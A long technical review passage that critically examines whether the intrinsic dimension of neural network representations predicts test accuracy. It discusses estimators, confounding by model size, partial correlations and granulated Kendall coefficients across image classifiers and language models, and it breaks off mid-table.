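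A defender of the estimates can reply that they were never meant to describe the limit of zero distance. Facco and colleagues look for the dimension on a plateau of scales, and Ansuini and colleagues state that the ID of real data always depends on scale. On that reading, the rise from one to two in the rectangle correctly reflects that the points now vary noticeably in two directions at the spacing of the sample. But a low estimate in the last hidden layer may then mean only that the network has greatly reduced the variation in most directions, without eliminating it. The difference may matter little for classification, because the output layer can make little use of variation that small unless its weights are very large. But the phrase "lies on a manifold of 12 dimensions" implies that there is no variation off the manifold.

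### Language models and a dimension of zero

Schulte and Rügamer found the same early rise in the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran 10,000 passages from a Wikipedia-based dataset through each model, took the activations at the last position of each passage and applied Gride at six scales.

For these models, the true ID is exactly zero in every layer. A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The possible texts of finite length are therefore countable (they can be numbered one by one). A model whose computation involves no randomness maps each text and position to a single point in each layer, so the attainable points are countable too, and any countable set has Hausdorff dimension zero.

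The pointwise dimension is also zero. If a point has probability *c*, every ball around it has at least that probability, however small the radius, so log μ(B(x, r)) / log r is at most log c / log r, which tends to zero as r shrinks. For a text with a probability of one in a million, this bound is 1 at a radius of 10^−6 and 0.1 at a radius of 10^−60. A sample of activations contains no distances as small as 10^−60.

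This result implies that every positive estimate for a language model is wrong as an estimate of the true ID. It also implies that the true ID, strictly defined, cannot help to explain why some models generalise better than others, because it is zero for a good model, a bad one and one with random weights.

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the same reasoning does not extend to images, even though a computer stores each pixel as one of a limited number of values and so can represent only finitely many images of a given size. They regard the discreteness of stored images as a technical approximation to light, which varies continuously, whereas words are discrete by nature and have no smooth path between them. This argument is conceptual and not part of the theorem. It implies that the true ID of an image representation refers to an idealised set of continuous images that no one has sampled.

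### What the estimates follow instead

The estimates behave consistently across architectures and training runs, so Schulte and Rügamer looked for the property that determines them. All three estimators use ratios of neighbour distances. In the early layers of the language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved the ratios closer to one and raised the estimates.

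For example, if every point had its two nearest neighbours at distances 10 and 11, the ratio would be 1.10 and TwoNN would estimate a dimension of 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances would lower the ratio to 1.05 and raise the estimate to 20.5. Doubling both distances would leave the ratio and the estimate unchanged.

They then tested several explanations for the growing distances. Ambient dimension is not the cause in the language models, because every layer has 4,096 units. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two activation vectors point in the same direction, barely changed across the layers, averaging about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia. The length of the activation vectors grew with depth, and its curve closely matched that of the neighbour distances.

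Vector length is only a partial explanation. Enlarging the cloud uniformly does not change the ratios between distances, so longer vectors can account for larger distances but not, by themselves, for a higher estimate. In the convolutional image classifiers, the vectors tended to get shorter with depth, but the estimates still rose and fell.

The closest match was with entropy. Schulte and Rügamer centred the activations of a layer, took the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between data points, and divided each by their sum to get shares pᵢ. The von Neumann entropy is then

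S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is high when the variance is spread over many linear directions and low when a few dominate. Four equal shares of the variance give an entropy of 1.39, and shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give 0.17. Across the layers of the language models, the entropy and the estimated ID followed closely similar curves, and the two were also strongly related in vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading ID estimates as a sign of how variance is distributed over linear directions.

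There is some theoretical support for this. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* applies TwoNN to a Gaussian cloud with a different variance along each axis. The squared distance between two random points is then a sum of squared normal variables, weighted by the variances. Approximating that sum gives a measure of dimension that depends only on how unequal the variances are. The paper calls the Gaussian model a strong assumption about the shape of the data.

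Trained layers do not fit that model well. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16, a Gaussian control with the same spread of variance over linear directions as the real activations gave a much higher estimate. Entropy therefore can't explain the level of the estimate, even if the two curves have the same shape across layers. The estimate must also reflect structure that the covariance misses, such as curvature or clustering. Schulte and Rügamer compared the curves in pretrained models, but an untrained network would be a harder test, because its TwoNN profile is flat while its count of principal components keeps the usual shape.

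### How much the calibration matters

Some later work tries to correct the estimators. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) simulate points in uniform balls of every candidate dimension and choose the dimension whose neighbour distances and angles best match the data. Their "full" calibration compares both the average angle between the directions to a point's neighbours and how tightly those angles cluster. Their "profiled" calibration ignores the average angle, because it shifts when some points lie much farther from the centre than others.

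On an artificial cloud of 70 dimensions with such uneven distances from the centre, the full version returned an estimate of 22.8 and the profiled version 66.7. When the group divided out the unevenness, which they knew because they had created it, the full version returned 71.9.

They then examined AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with samples of 500 images per category. Profiled calibration, TwoNN and the MLE estimator all gave estimates that rose and then fell through the layers. At the layer where the profiled estimate peaked, it was between 115 and 248, depending on the network, and the full estimate was between 17 and 37. The lower range overlaps with Pope and colleagues' figures for raw ImageNet images, while the higher range is far above them. The true dimension of these layers is unknown, so the data cannot show which estimate is closer to it. The two estimates converged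 towards the output, so the dispute over calibration affects the peak much more than the layers that the claim about test error depends on.

### What the critique leaves standing

Four years before Schulte and Rügamer made the main objection in full, Brown and colleagues had answered it by arguing that consistent comparisons are enough. The theorem undermines this reply for comparisons between layers, including one that Brown and colleagues use, the ratio of the highest estimate in any layer to the estimate in the last. If the true ID never rises from one layer to the next, its maximum is always at the first layer measured, so a later peak in the estimates reflects something other than the true ID.

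For comparisons between networks, the theorem implies only that the true ID of each network's last hidden layer is no higher than that of the input images. This limit is the same for every network, and the networks' true IDs can rank in any order below it. Schulte and Rügamer do not test whether the estimates correlate with accuracy across networks, and their results neither confirm nor contradict the correlation of 0.94 in the 2019 paper.

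That correlation can be stated in terms of distances alone. Under the TwoNN formula, ResNet-152's estimate of about 12 means that a typical point's second neighbour is about 6 per cent farther away than its first, and AlexNet's estimate of about 25 means about 3 per cent. Networks with a wider relative gap between first and second neighbours made fewer errors on the test set, and this holds whether or not the points lie on a manifold. The curved-manifold explanation does require the estimates to be dimensions, and it loses much of its support if they are not.

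The critique is also a reason to examine the correlation between estimated ID and test error more closely. Random error in the estimates would only weaken a real correlation across networks, but error that varied with something that also affects accuracy, such as network size or how unevenly the activations are scaled, could produce a correlation by itself. If entropy follows estimated ID across networks as closely as it does across layers, it might predict test error equally well, and it would be easier to interpret. Ansuini and colleagues did not find the same relation with their count of principal components, but that count and entropy summarise the eigenvalues in different ways.

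## Comparisons across pretrained image classifiers

For the correlation of 0.94, Ansuini and colleagues drew 2,000 images at random from all the categories of the ImageNet training set and applied TwoNN to the last hidden layer of each network. The layer profiles used single-category samples instead. For the correlation, they repeated the draw five times, took 20 random subsets of 1,800 images from each draw, and averaged the resulting 100 estimates.

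The estimated intrinsic dimension fell from about 25 for AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the networks, to about 12 for ResNet-152, while top-5 error fell from about 21 to about 6 per cent. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.99 among the five ResNets, and the relation was also tight among the VGG networks. The estimates do not simply reflect the width of the layer, because the three deeper ResNets had lower estimates than ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 despite having 2,048 units in that layer rather than 512.

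### Limits of the 2019 comparison

Fourteen networks is a small sample, and the networks are not independent. They come from three families, and four of the eight VGGs are copies of the other four with batch normalisation added, a step that rescales activations during training. If they were treated as independent draws from a larger population of networks, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the coefficient would run from about 0.82 to 0.98. AlexNet has a large influence on Pearson's coefficient because its error is nearly twice that of the next-worst network. The ResNet figure does not depend on AlexNet, but it is based on only five networks.

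Accuracy in this set improved along with many other properties of the networks. The three families date from 2012, 2014 and 2015, and the best networks in each were more accurate than the best in the one before. The five ResNets differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones make fewer errors, so any quantity that changes steadily with depth would correlate closely with error among them, even the number of layers. The last hidden layers being compared also differ in kind, since a VGG network's is fully connected and a ResNet's is an average over positions in the image.

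Ansuini and colleagues call ID a predictor, but they did not use it to predict the error of any network outside the set that produced the correlation. Predicting test error from ID requires fitting a line to networks whose test error is already known. Even for the original 14 networks, where the correlation was 0.94, the line's predictions would typically be off by about a third of the standard deviation in test error, and AlexNet accounts for much of that spread.

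The paper's appendix contains a less favourable result. The group trained the same VGG-16 design 50 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the random starting weights. Across these networks, the correlation between last-hidden-layer ID and accuracy was −0.003. They attribute this to how little the accuracies varied, and conclude that the differences among the ImageNet networks come mostly from architecture. That is a fair reading, but ID would not have helped an engineer choose between several training runs of one design.

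The sampling also makes it less clear what the estimates measured. Two thousand images over 1,000 categories is about two per category. In a subset of 1,800, roughly 46 per cent of images have fewer than two others from their own category, so at least one of their two nearest neighbours must come from another category. About 30 per cent have exactly one other. If a network packs each category into a tight cluster, such an image has a very close first neighbour and a distant second one, and the large ratio between the two distances lowers the TwoNN estimate.

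The effect could be substantial. If the ratios were those of an 18-dimensional cloud, except that for 30 per cent of the images the second neighbour was 20 per cent farther away than the first, the estimate would fall from 18 to about 11. A network that separates categories well would then have a low estimated ID because of that separation, whatever the shape of each category's cloud.

In VGG-16, the estimated intrinsic dimension stayed stable between roughly 1,000 and 10,000 images, even though the share of images with exactly one companion fell from more than a third to almost none. This is evidence against the effect in VGG-16, but Ansuini and colleagues checked only that network's last hidden layer, so it doesn't rule out the effect in the more accurate ResNets.

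It is also unclear how far the relation extends below an ID of 12. The group argue that the output layer of a network with 1,000 categories should have an ID of at least about 10, because ten yes-or-no coordinates give 1,024 combinations. If a similar floor applied to the last hidden layer, networks more accurate than ResNet-152 could have only a slightly lower ID. But the argument depends on every coordinate acting as a binary switch. A linear output layer can pick out each of 1,000 points spaced around a circle, which has an ID of one.

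### The ConvNeXt study

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer networks in their study of alignment between vision models and the human brain. They began with ConvNeXt, a family of convolutional networks that borrows design features from vision transformers. Using one family let them vary size and training data while keeping the design fixed.

They list 60 ConvNeXt models, 36 trained on images alone and 24 trained first on images with captions. The number of independent cases is smaller because the list includes some networks both before and after fine-tuning (further training on the target task) and some at two image resolutions.

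The images came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of photographs that volunteers looked at inside a brain scanner. This avoids one weakness of the 2019 design, which used training images. Yu and colleagues used the MLE estimator, averaging the estimates of all points, with K = 100 neighbours at first. Models with lower ID had higher accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Their activations were also better at predicting those of the most accurate model and the activity in a region of the visual cortex that responds to images of bodies. Yu and colleagues describe all three relations as statistically significant.

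They then varied K. As K grew, the estimated ID fell and its correlation with accuracy weakened. Two other estimators, MOM and MADA, gave the same pattern. MOM compares the average distance to the K nearest neighbours with the distance to the farthest of them, and MADA compares the distances to the K-th and (K/2)-th neighbours. At large K the correlations could change sign.

To check that the number of images did not explain the result, they picked one image at random for each model, took its 1,000 nearest neighbours and estimated ID within that set. The correlations stayed significant across a range of K and for all three estimators. With 1,000 images drawn at random from the whole collection, the correlations were weaker and depended on K. Random sampling widens each neighbourhood, so the weaker correlations fit the idea that small scales matter most. The test is limited, though, because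 it examines each model's local geometry around only one image.

The last step extended the comparison to 51 models: 20 ConvNeXts, 20 ResNets, eight ResMLPs (networks that use plain linear layers instead of convolutions) and three vision transformers. Pooling the families weakened the correlations slightly, but they remained significant, and the average ID did not differ systematically between families. ID also correlated significantly with accuracy within the ResNet and ResMLP families.

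The ResNet result is the most useful of these because its models differ in training as well as in size. The set has five differently trained versions at each of four depths, from 18 to 152 layers, whereas the 2019 set had only one model at each depth.

### Choosing the scale after seeing the results

For the 51 models, Yu and colleagues set K to 50 when relating ID to accuracy and to 1,000 when relating it to brain activity, because these values had worked best in the earlier ConvNeXt analysis. Trying several scales and reporting only the best one overstates the correlation on average, because a scale does best in a given sample partly by chance.

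The size of this effect depends on the true correlation. With 20 models and no true correlation, the median size of a single coefficient is about 0.15, while the median size of the largest of six independent coefficients is about 0.37. If the true coefficient is 0.8, taking the best of six independent estimates adds only about 0.1. The real inflation is smaller in both cases because estimates at neighbouring scales use many of the same distances and are far from independent. Selection is therefore unlikely to have produced a strong correlation where none exists, but it makes the reported strength an upper estimate and matters more for modest correlations.

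The choice of K = 50 was based on ConvNeXts, so the later significant correlations within the two other families, 28 ResNets and ResMLPs in total, are a fair test of that scale. The pooled correlation for all 51 models is a weaker test because 20 of them are ConvNeXts. The agreement between the three estimators is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because all three use the same neighbour distances in the same networks.

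A more serious difficulty is that the best scale differs between studies. In their paper on embedding dimension and distributional convergence, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and estimated ID separately for each category. Each pairing of a network and a category gave one data point, for a total of 50 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100. They tried K from 100 to 500 on CIFAR-10 and from 20 to 100 on CIFAR-100. The correlation between ID and generalisation error rose with K on both datasets, and they concluded that a category's global dimension predicts generalisation better than its local dimension.

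The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the studies differ in design. The CIFAR study measured the gap between losses and compared categories as well as networks, whereas the alignment study used ImageNet accuracy and compared only networks. They also use "global" differently. The CIFAR samples held 500 images per category for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100, so the largest K covered a whole category. Fifty neighbours in a collection of thousands of mixed photographs may likewise be images with similar content. If so, the best scale in both studies is a neighbourhood of similar images, but neither study tested this.

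Even if this reading is right, choosing K remains a practical problem. ID is attractive because it can be estimated without labels, but both groups of experiments found the best K by comparing ID with measured performance, which requires labels. Someone with a new set of unlabelled images would have to choose K another way, and with a poor choice the correlation might have the opposite sign. TwoNN leaves less room for tuning because its scale depends only on the number of images. A stricter procedure would fix the scale on one family of models and report results only for others, or choose it based on how stable the estimates are, without looking at accuracy.

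### Model size and pretraining data

Yu and colleagues, who linked larger networks to lower ID, also found a correlation of 0.949 between the logarithm of the parameter count and ImageNet-1K accuracy among the ConvNeXts. Parameter count therefore correlated with performance as strongly as ID had in 2019. Because parameters can be counted without images or an estimator, ID has to be judged against that alternative.

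Models pretrained on larger datasets also tended to have lower ID and higher accuracy. Most of the image-only ConvNeXts were pretrained on one of three versions of ImageNet, with 1,000, about 12,000 or about 22,000 categories, so the group could compare them by amount of data.

In the list of models, however, size varies with pretraining data. The three smallest sizes, atto, femto and pico, were trained only on ImageNet-1K. The XLarge models were all pretrained on the 22,000-category set, and the XXLarge models on a much larger collection of captioned photographs. Comparing pretraining sets without accounting for size therefore partly compares small networks with large ones. The Tiny and Small models allow a cleaner test, since the list has versions of both pretrained on each of the three ImageNet sets.

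Accuracy figures in the distributional convergence paper suggest that model size matters more than the choice of pretraining set. Pretraining on 22,000 categories instead of 12,000 changed ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy from 84.19 to 84.10 per cent and ConvNeXt-Small's from 85.32 to 85.75 per cent. Moving from Tiny to Small added between 1.1 and 1.7 percentage points.

That paper also reports that lower last-layer ID went with higher accuracy across ten ConvNeXts, with accuracies from 82.88 to 88.62 per cent. But ranking these models by size gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The larger model is more accurate in 41 of the 42 pairs that differ in nominal size, and the exception is an XLarge model that trails a Large one by 0.09 points. A strong correlation with ID in such a set is therefore very weak evidence that ID helps predict accuracy once size is known.

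### Linear dimension, with the opposite sign

The largest set of ordinary classifiers gives a seemingly contradictory result. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, analysed 52 ImageNet models from 13 families, including the vision transformer families ViT and Swin. The models range from 1.2 million to 306 million parameters and from 58.1 to 85.8 per cent accuracy. Yadav passed 2,000 images through each model and computed the participation ratio of the representation just before the classification layer.

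Networks with a higher ratio tended to be more accurate. The Pearson correlation was 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.64 when the same networks processed CIFAR-10 images. The ImageNet correlation rose to 0.67 after Yadav removed the linear effect of log parameter count. Eleven networks that Yadav trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. MobileNetV3-Small had a ratio of 1.9 and an accuracy of 84.0 per cent, and DenseNet-121 had a ratio of 4.2 and an accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

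Yadav finds that models with stronger "total compression", defined as the logarithm of the last layer's participation ratio divided by the first layer's, tend to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.65 on ImageNet). This headline result could be mistaken for support for the ID claim. More accurate models also have a higher participation ratio in the last layer, so they can show more compression only by having a much higher one in the first layer. The result therefore depends on the first layer and gives no reason to expect accurate models to have few dimensions in the last.

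Linear dimension and ID can move in opposite directions because they measure different properties of the same point cloud. Yadav mentions neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier late in training to gather each category around a single point, with all the points equally far apart. With 1,000 such categories, the cluster centres vary equally along 999 directions, so if the clusters are very tight, the participation ratio is close to 999. An estimate of ID from nearby neighbours, given enough images per category, depends only on the shape inside each cluster and could be 5 or 10. Better separation between categories would raise the linear dimension and leave the local ID low.

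The same picture may explain why the correlations in the alignment study weakened or changed sign at large K. A neighbourhood that covers many categories mixes the shape of the clusters with the arrangement of their centres. If accurate networks space the centres more evenly, the distances to far neighbours become more alike, which raises the estimated dimension. This is a conjecture, but it suggests that the claim about test error has to be stated for a particular measure and scale. The general claim that better classifiers have lower-dimensional representations is false for the participation ratio.

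Linear dimension also depends on factors other than accuracy. *TopoNets* (2025) trained networks with an additional objective that makes neighbouring units respond alike, as neurons do in the visual cortex. Across versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the smoothness of this layout explained the fall in effective dimension better than ImageNet accuracy did. Its networks were also more accurate than an earlier kind of brain-like network with the same effective dimension.

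### Vision transformers and training checkpoints

There is much less evidence for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. The set of 51 models includes three, but they were trained with MAE, a self-supervised method in which a network reconstructs hidden parts of an image, so they are not typical classifiers. Yadav includes transformers with ordinary supervised training, but measures linear dimension. Neither study relates local ID to accuracy across a sizeable group of supervised vision transformers.

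Layer-by-layer studies suggest that the pattern seen in convolutional networks may not carry over unchanged to other architectures. *Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning* (2023) uses tools from topology to measure how the data change from layer to layer. It finds gradual simplification in convolutional networks and the language model BERT, but not in every type of architecture. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) uses pretrained transformers to classify time series such as sensor recordings, and gets the highest accuracy from the middle layers, where the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension first peaks. This result compares layers of one model rather than different models, and the task is far from the one the networks were trained on, but it shows that a high estimate can accompany a more useful representation.

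Comparisons of checkpoints, the saved states of one network during training, give mixed results. *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning* (2022) compares the MST dimension of the last layer with test accuracy at successive epochs (passes through the training data) in several convolutional networks, and the result agrees with the 2019 correlation. A related measure based on loops in the data correlated with accuracy at −0.87. However, a network normally becomes more accurate as it trains, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily during training will correlate with accuracy in this design.

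Intrinsic dimension (ID) does not always change steadily during training. When Ansuini and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the ID of the last hidden layer fell for about half an epoch, then rose slowly and settled at a higher value. The network did not overfit during the rise. In that run, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest ID would have meant stopping within the first epoch.

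## Whether the correlation survives controls for model size and training settings

Networks that differ in the ID of their last hidden layer usually differ in other ways too, and some of those differences could produce the correlation by affecting both ID and test error. Among pretrained classifiers, the main possible confounders are parameter count, architecture family and pretraining data, because the more accurate networks tend to be larger, newer and trained on more images.

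Training settings could also explain the correlation. The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights, the batch size is the number of examples behind each update, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every step. Brown and colleagues found that regularisation lowers the last layer's ID and also changes accuracy, so a setting such as weight decay could drive both.

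A confounded correlation can still give good predictions for new models drawn from the same mix, but it fails when someone compares models of equal size or tries to improve a network by lowering its ID.

### Partial correlation and the size of the network

To compute the partial correlation between ID and accuracy given size, one fits a line that predicts each model's ID from the logarithm of its parameter count, fits another that predicts accuracy from the same logarithm, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. The result depends only on the three ordinary correlations. With *x* for ID, *y* for accuracy and *z* for log parameter count, it is

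r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If size were the only link between ID and accuracy, the correlation between them would be r_xz · r_yz, the product of their separate correlations with size. Subtracting this product from the observed correlation leaves the part that size does not account for.

In their study of alignment with the brain, Yu and colleagues give two of the three correlations among model size, ID and accuracy: −0.756 for size and ID, and 0.949 for size and accuracy. Multiplying them shows that size alone would produce a correlation of about −0.72 between ID and accuracy, which many readers would call strong.

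They don't give a value in the text for the third correlation, between ID and accuracy, and they don't report a partial correlation. What remains of the correlation after controlling for size therefore has to be calculated from assumed values. The last column of the table gives the share of the variance in accuracy that ID would explain beyond the 90 per cent that size explains alone.

| Assumed correlation between ID and accuracy | Partial correlation, given log parameter count | Extra variance in accuracy explained |
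|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | +0.57 | 3.2 points |
| −0.72 | −0.01 | 0.0 points |
| −0.80 | −0.40 | 1.6 points |
| −0.85 | −0.64 | 4.1 points |
| −0.90 | −0.88 | 7.8 points |

The partial correlation is very sensitive to the assumed correlation between ID and accuracy. As the assumed value goes from −0.72 to −0.90, the partial correlation goes from zero to a nearly perfect negative correlation. If the assumed correlation is weaker than about −0.72, the partial correlation becomes positive, so among models of equal size a higher ID would go with higher accuracy. If all three correlations come from the same models, the one between ID and accuracy must lie between −0.92 and −0.51, which rules out a correlation as strong as the 0.94 reported in 2019.

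Even with a high partial correlation, intrinsic dimension would add little to predictions, because model size already explains 90 per cent of the variance. It could still help in choosing between models of the same size, which parameter count cannot distinguish.

If Yu and colleagues are right that larger model size improves accuracy by lowering intrinsic dimension, controlling for size is a mistake because it removes part of the effect under study.

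The two published correlations can be used to test the strong version of this account. If size affected accuracy only through ID, the correlation between size and accuracy would equal the correlation between size and ID multiplied by the correlation between ID and accuracy, so its strength could not exceed 0.756. It is 0.949, so in a linear model the estimated ID cannot be the only route. Measurement error could still save the account, because a noisy estimate of ID would correlate less with size than the true ID does, but noise would have to make up at least 37 per cent of the variance in estimated ID across the models.

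On the other hand, the calculation leaves some of the effect of size in the prediction errors, because it removes only a straight-line effect of log parameter count and accuracy levels off as networks grow. In the ConvNeXt accuracies listed in Yu and colleagues' paper on distributional convergence, going from Nano to Tiny adds 1.3 percentage points, while going from Large to XLarge adds nothing. The calculation also ignores pretraining data, which varies with size in this family.

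### Comparing networks that differ in one setting

Training networks with every combination of a few settings controls for those settings much better than adjusting for differences afterwards. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They used three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000.

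In "Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them", Jiang et al. stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, so that differences in how well the networks fit the training data would not predict the generalisation gap. They then tested more than 40 proposed predictors of the gap, based on parameter counts, weight norms, the sharpness of the loss around the final weights, and the course of training. None was based on the intrinsic dimension of representations.

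Their main tool is the granulated Kendall coefficient. For a setting *i*, they take a group of networks that differ only in that setting, compute the ordinary Kendall coefficient τ between the predictor and the gap within the group, and average over all *mᵢ* such groups. They then average over the *n* settings:

ψᵢ = (1/mᵢ) · Σ τ(networks that differ only in setting i)

Ψ = (1/n) · Σ ψᵢ

A hypothetical example with four networks illustrates the difference. Two shallow networks have IDs of 20 and 21 and test errors of 10 and 9 per cent at a low and a high learning rate, respectively. Two deep networks have IDs of 12 and 13 and errors of 6 and 5 per cent at the same learning rates. In four of the six pairs, the network with the higher ID also has the higher error, so Kendall's coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Comparing networks that differ only in depth gives ψ = 1, and comparing those that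 differ only in learning rate gives ψ = −1, so the average, Ψ, is zero. In this example, ID correctly predicts which depth generalises better but incorrectly predicts which learning rate does.

Jiang and colleagues give a similar case from their own networks, where a predictor that ranked networks by depth and ordered those of equal depth at random would have an ordinary coefficient of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11. They recommend varying many settings because, when only one or two change, those settings may themselves cause the changes in both the predictor and the gap.

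In their results, parameter count, a pure measure of size, had a coefficient of −0.909 across depth and −0.171 across width, meaning that larger networks had smaller gaps. Its coefficient was exactly zero for the other five settings, which do not change the number of parameters. If ID were only an indirect measure of size, its coefficients should follow the same pattern, high for depth and width and zero for learning rate, dropout and weight decay. By contrast, the best predictor in the study, a measure of sharpness scaled to the size of the weights, had positive coefficients for all seven settings and a Ψ of 0.516.

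Jiang and colleagues also tested for conditional independence. For pairs of networks, the test measures how much knowing which network has the higher predictor value helps determine which has the larger generalisation gap, once the values of up to two settings are known. Scores range from 0 to 1. Parameter count scored 0.00 and the best sharpness measure scored 0.054, about what the true gap would score after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. They present these methods as only a small step towards identifying causes.

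### Linear dimension at equal parameter count

Yadav, a single-author preprint, is the only study of a large set of pretrained classifiers here that reports partial correlations, though for linear dimension and not for ID. The table gives the correlations with accuracy for ImageNet images, before and after controlling for log parameter count, and the partial correlations for CIFAR-10 images passed through the same networks.

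| Quantity | ImageNet, raw | ImageNet, partial | CIFAR-10, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio of the last layer | +0.50 | +0.67 | +0.75 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 | −0.72 |
| Highest participation ratio in any layer | +0.58 | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| Lowest participation ratio in any layer | −0.51 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Number of layers | +0.64 | +0.61 | +0.52 |

The last layer's partial correlation of 0.75 is for CIFAR-10, although the abstract gives it directly after describing the ImageNet classifiers. Yadav calls the last layer's participation ratio the strongest single predictor, but this is also true only for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, total compression and the highest participation ratio in any layer both have stronger partial correlations.

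Controlling for size strengthened the last-layer correlation, and Yadav concludes that dimension is not merely a stand-in for size. That conclusion is sound for this measure, but the increase needs no special explanation. If the participation ratio were unrelated to size, and size correlated with accuracy at 0.67, removing the part of accuracy that size explains would raise the correlation from 0.50 to a partial correlation of 0.67.

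Depth, last-layer width and architecture family also remain uncontrolled. The number of layers alone has a higher raw correlation with ImageNet accuracy than the last layer's participation ratio does, and the width of the last layer sets an upper limit on that ratio. Family matters most, because parameter count is a poor guide to capability across 13 families. The four VGG networks have 133 to 144 million parameters and accuracies of 69 to 74 per cent, while the eight EfficientNets have 5 to 66 million and reach 78 to 84 per cent. After adjustment for size, the VGGs appear as large networks that underperform, so any geometric feature peculiar to them looks like a cause of poor accuracy.

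Subtracting each family's average from its members would remove this problem. It would also leave at most 39 independent comparisons, because the 52 models come from 13 families. Yadav calculates p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰, as if all the models were independent.

### Adding noise to the features

Yadav also changed dimension directly to try to show that it affects accuracy. The experiment used a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 86 to 88 per cent. At test time, Yadav added Gaussian noise of increasing strength to the last hidden layer's activations and recorded the participation ratio and the accuracy. Over 21 measurements, the correlation between the change in dimension and the change in accuracy was −0.94. Uniform noise, dropout and salt-and-pepper noise, tested on the ResNet-18, gave correlations between −0.91 and −0.99.

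The correlation here has the opposite sign to the one across the 52 models, where networks with a higher participation ratio were more accurate. If dimension had a causal effect on accuracy, a higher dimension would have to raise accuracy in one case and lower it in the other.

A simpler explanation is that noise separately raises the participation ratio and lowers accuracy. Independent noise adds the same variance to every direction, which evens out the eigenvalues and pushes the participation ratio towards the number of units. Noise also blurs the differences between categories, which makes classification less accurate. Any other quantity that noise increases, such as the average length of the activation vectors, would then correlate with the loss of accuracy just as well.

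The individual results also suggest that dimension has little effect of its own. In the ResNet-18, the strongest noise raised the participation ratio from 9.8 to 228.8, and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. The DenseNet lost 75.7 points, which left it close to random guessing, and this one result probably accounts for much of the pooled correlation. For similar increases in dimension, the accuracy loss varied with the type of noise. In the ResNet-18, dropout raised the ratio by 41.5 and lowered accuracy by 0.86 points, while salt-and-pepper noise raised the ratio by 44.2 and lowered accuracy by 0.41 points. These losses amount to 86 and 41 additional errors on 10,000 test images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

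Yadav then lowered the dimension by keeping only the leading principal components of the layer. In all three networks, keeping nine components left accuracy within 0.2 points of the original, while keeping eight lowered it by 2 to 3.3 points. Yadav treats this as an improvement in geometry that maintains accuracy, and as evidence of causation in the other direction, but accuracy did not improve. The sudden drop between nine and eight can also be explained without treating dimension as a cause. The centres of ten well-separated categories span nine directions, so removing the ninth component begins to merge categories.

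### A precedent from the dimension of the weight path

Researchers have tested the dimension of the weight path as a predictor of the generalisation gap much more thoroughly than the dimension of representations. The early correlations were as promising as those for representations, and other researchers then applied the controls described above.

Birdal and colleagues trained AlexNet and several smaller networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with various learning rates and batch sizes. They estimated the MST dimension of the last 1,000 steps of each training path for AlexNet and the last 200 for the other networks. For AlexNet, the Kendall coefficient between dimension and generalisation gap was 0.933 at a batch size of 64, 0.357 at 100 and 0.733 at 128, with an average p-value of 0.0157. The networks in each comparison differed in learning rate, so the design is vulnerable to the problem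 Jiang and colleagues describe.

Adding the dimension of the latest 50 training steps to the loss as a penalty raised a small network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the largest gains where the learning rate was poorly chosen. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the dimension deliberately, but the penalty also alters training in other ways, which could account for the gain.

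Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023), in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*, measured the distance between two sets of weights by how differently they perform on the training examples, instead of by the ordinary Euclidean distance. With ℓ for the loss and z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, their distance is

ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) · Σ |ℓ(w, zᵢ) − ℓ(w′, zᵢ)|

They trained networks on a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes and found that this loss-based dimension correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than the Euclidean one in every case. Besides the ordinary coefficients, they reported Ψ, which was mostly high (for example, 0.84 for the loss-based dimension of AlexNet).

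Tan and colleagues repeated the grid with the same networks and data. They trained fully connected networks of five and seven layers (FCN-5 and FCN-7) on California house prices and on MNIST, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. The table compares the Spearman correlations with the gap in the two studies. The last column gives the correlation Tan and colleagues found for the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts.

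| Network and data | Euclidean, Dupuis | Euclidean, Tan | Loss-based, Dupuis | Loss-based, Tan | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-5, housing | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
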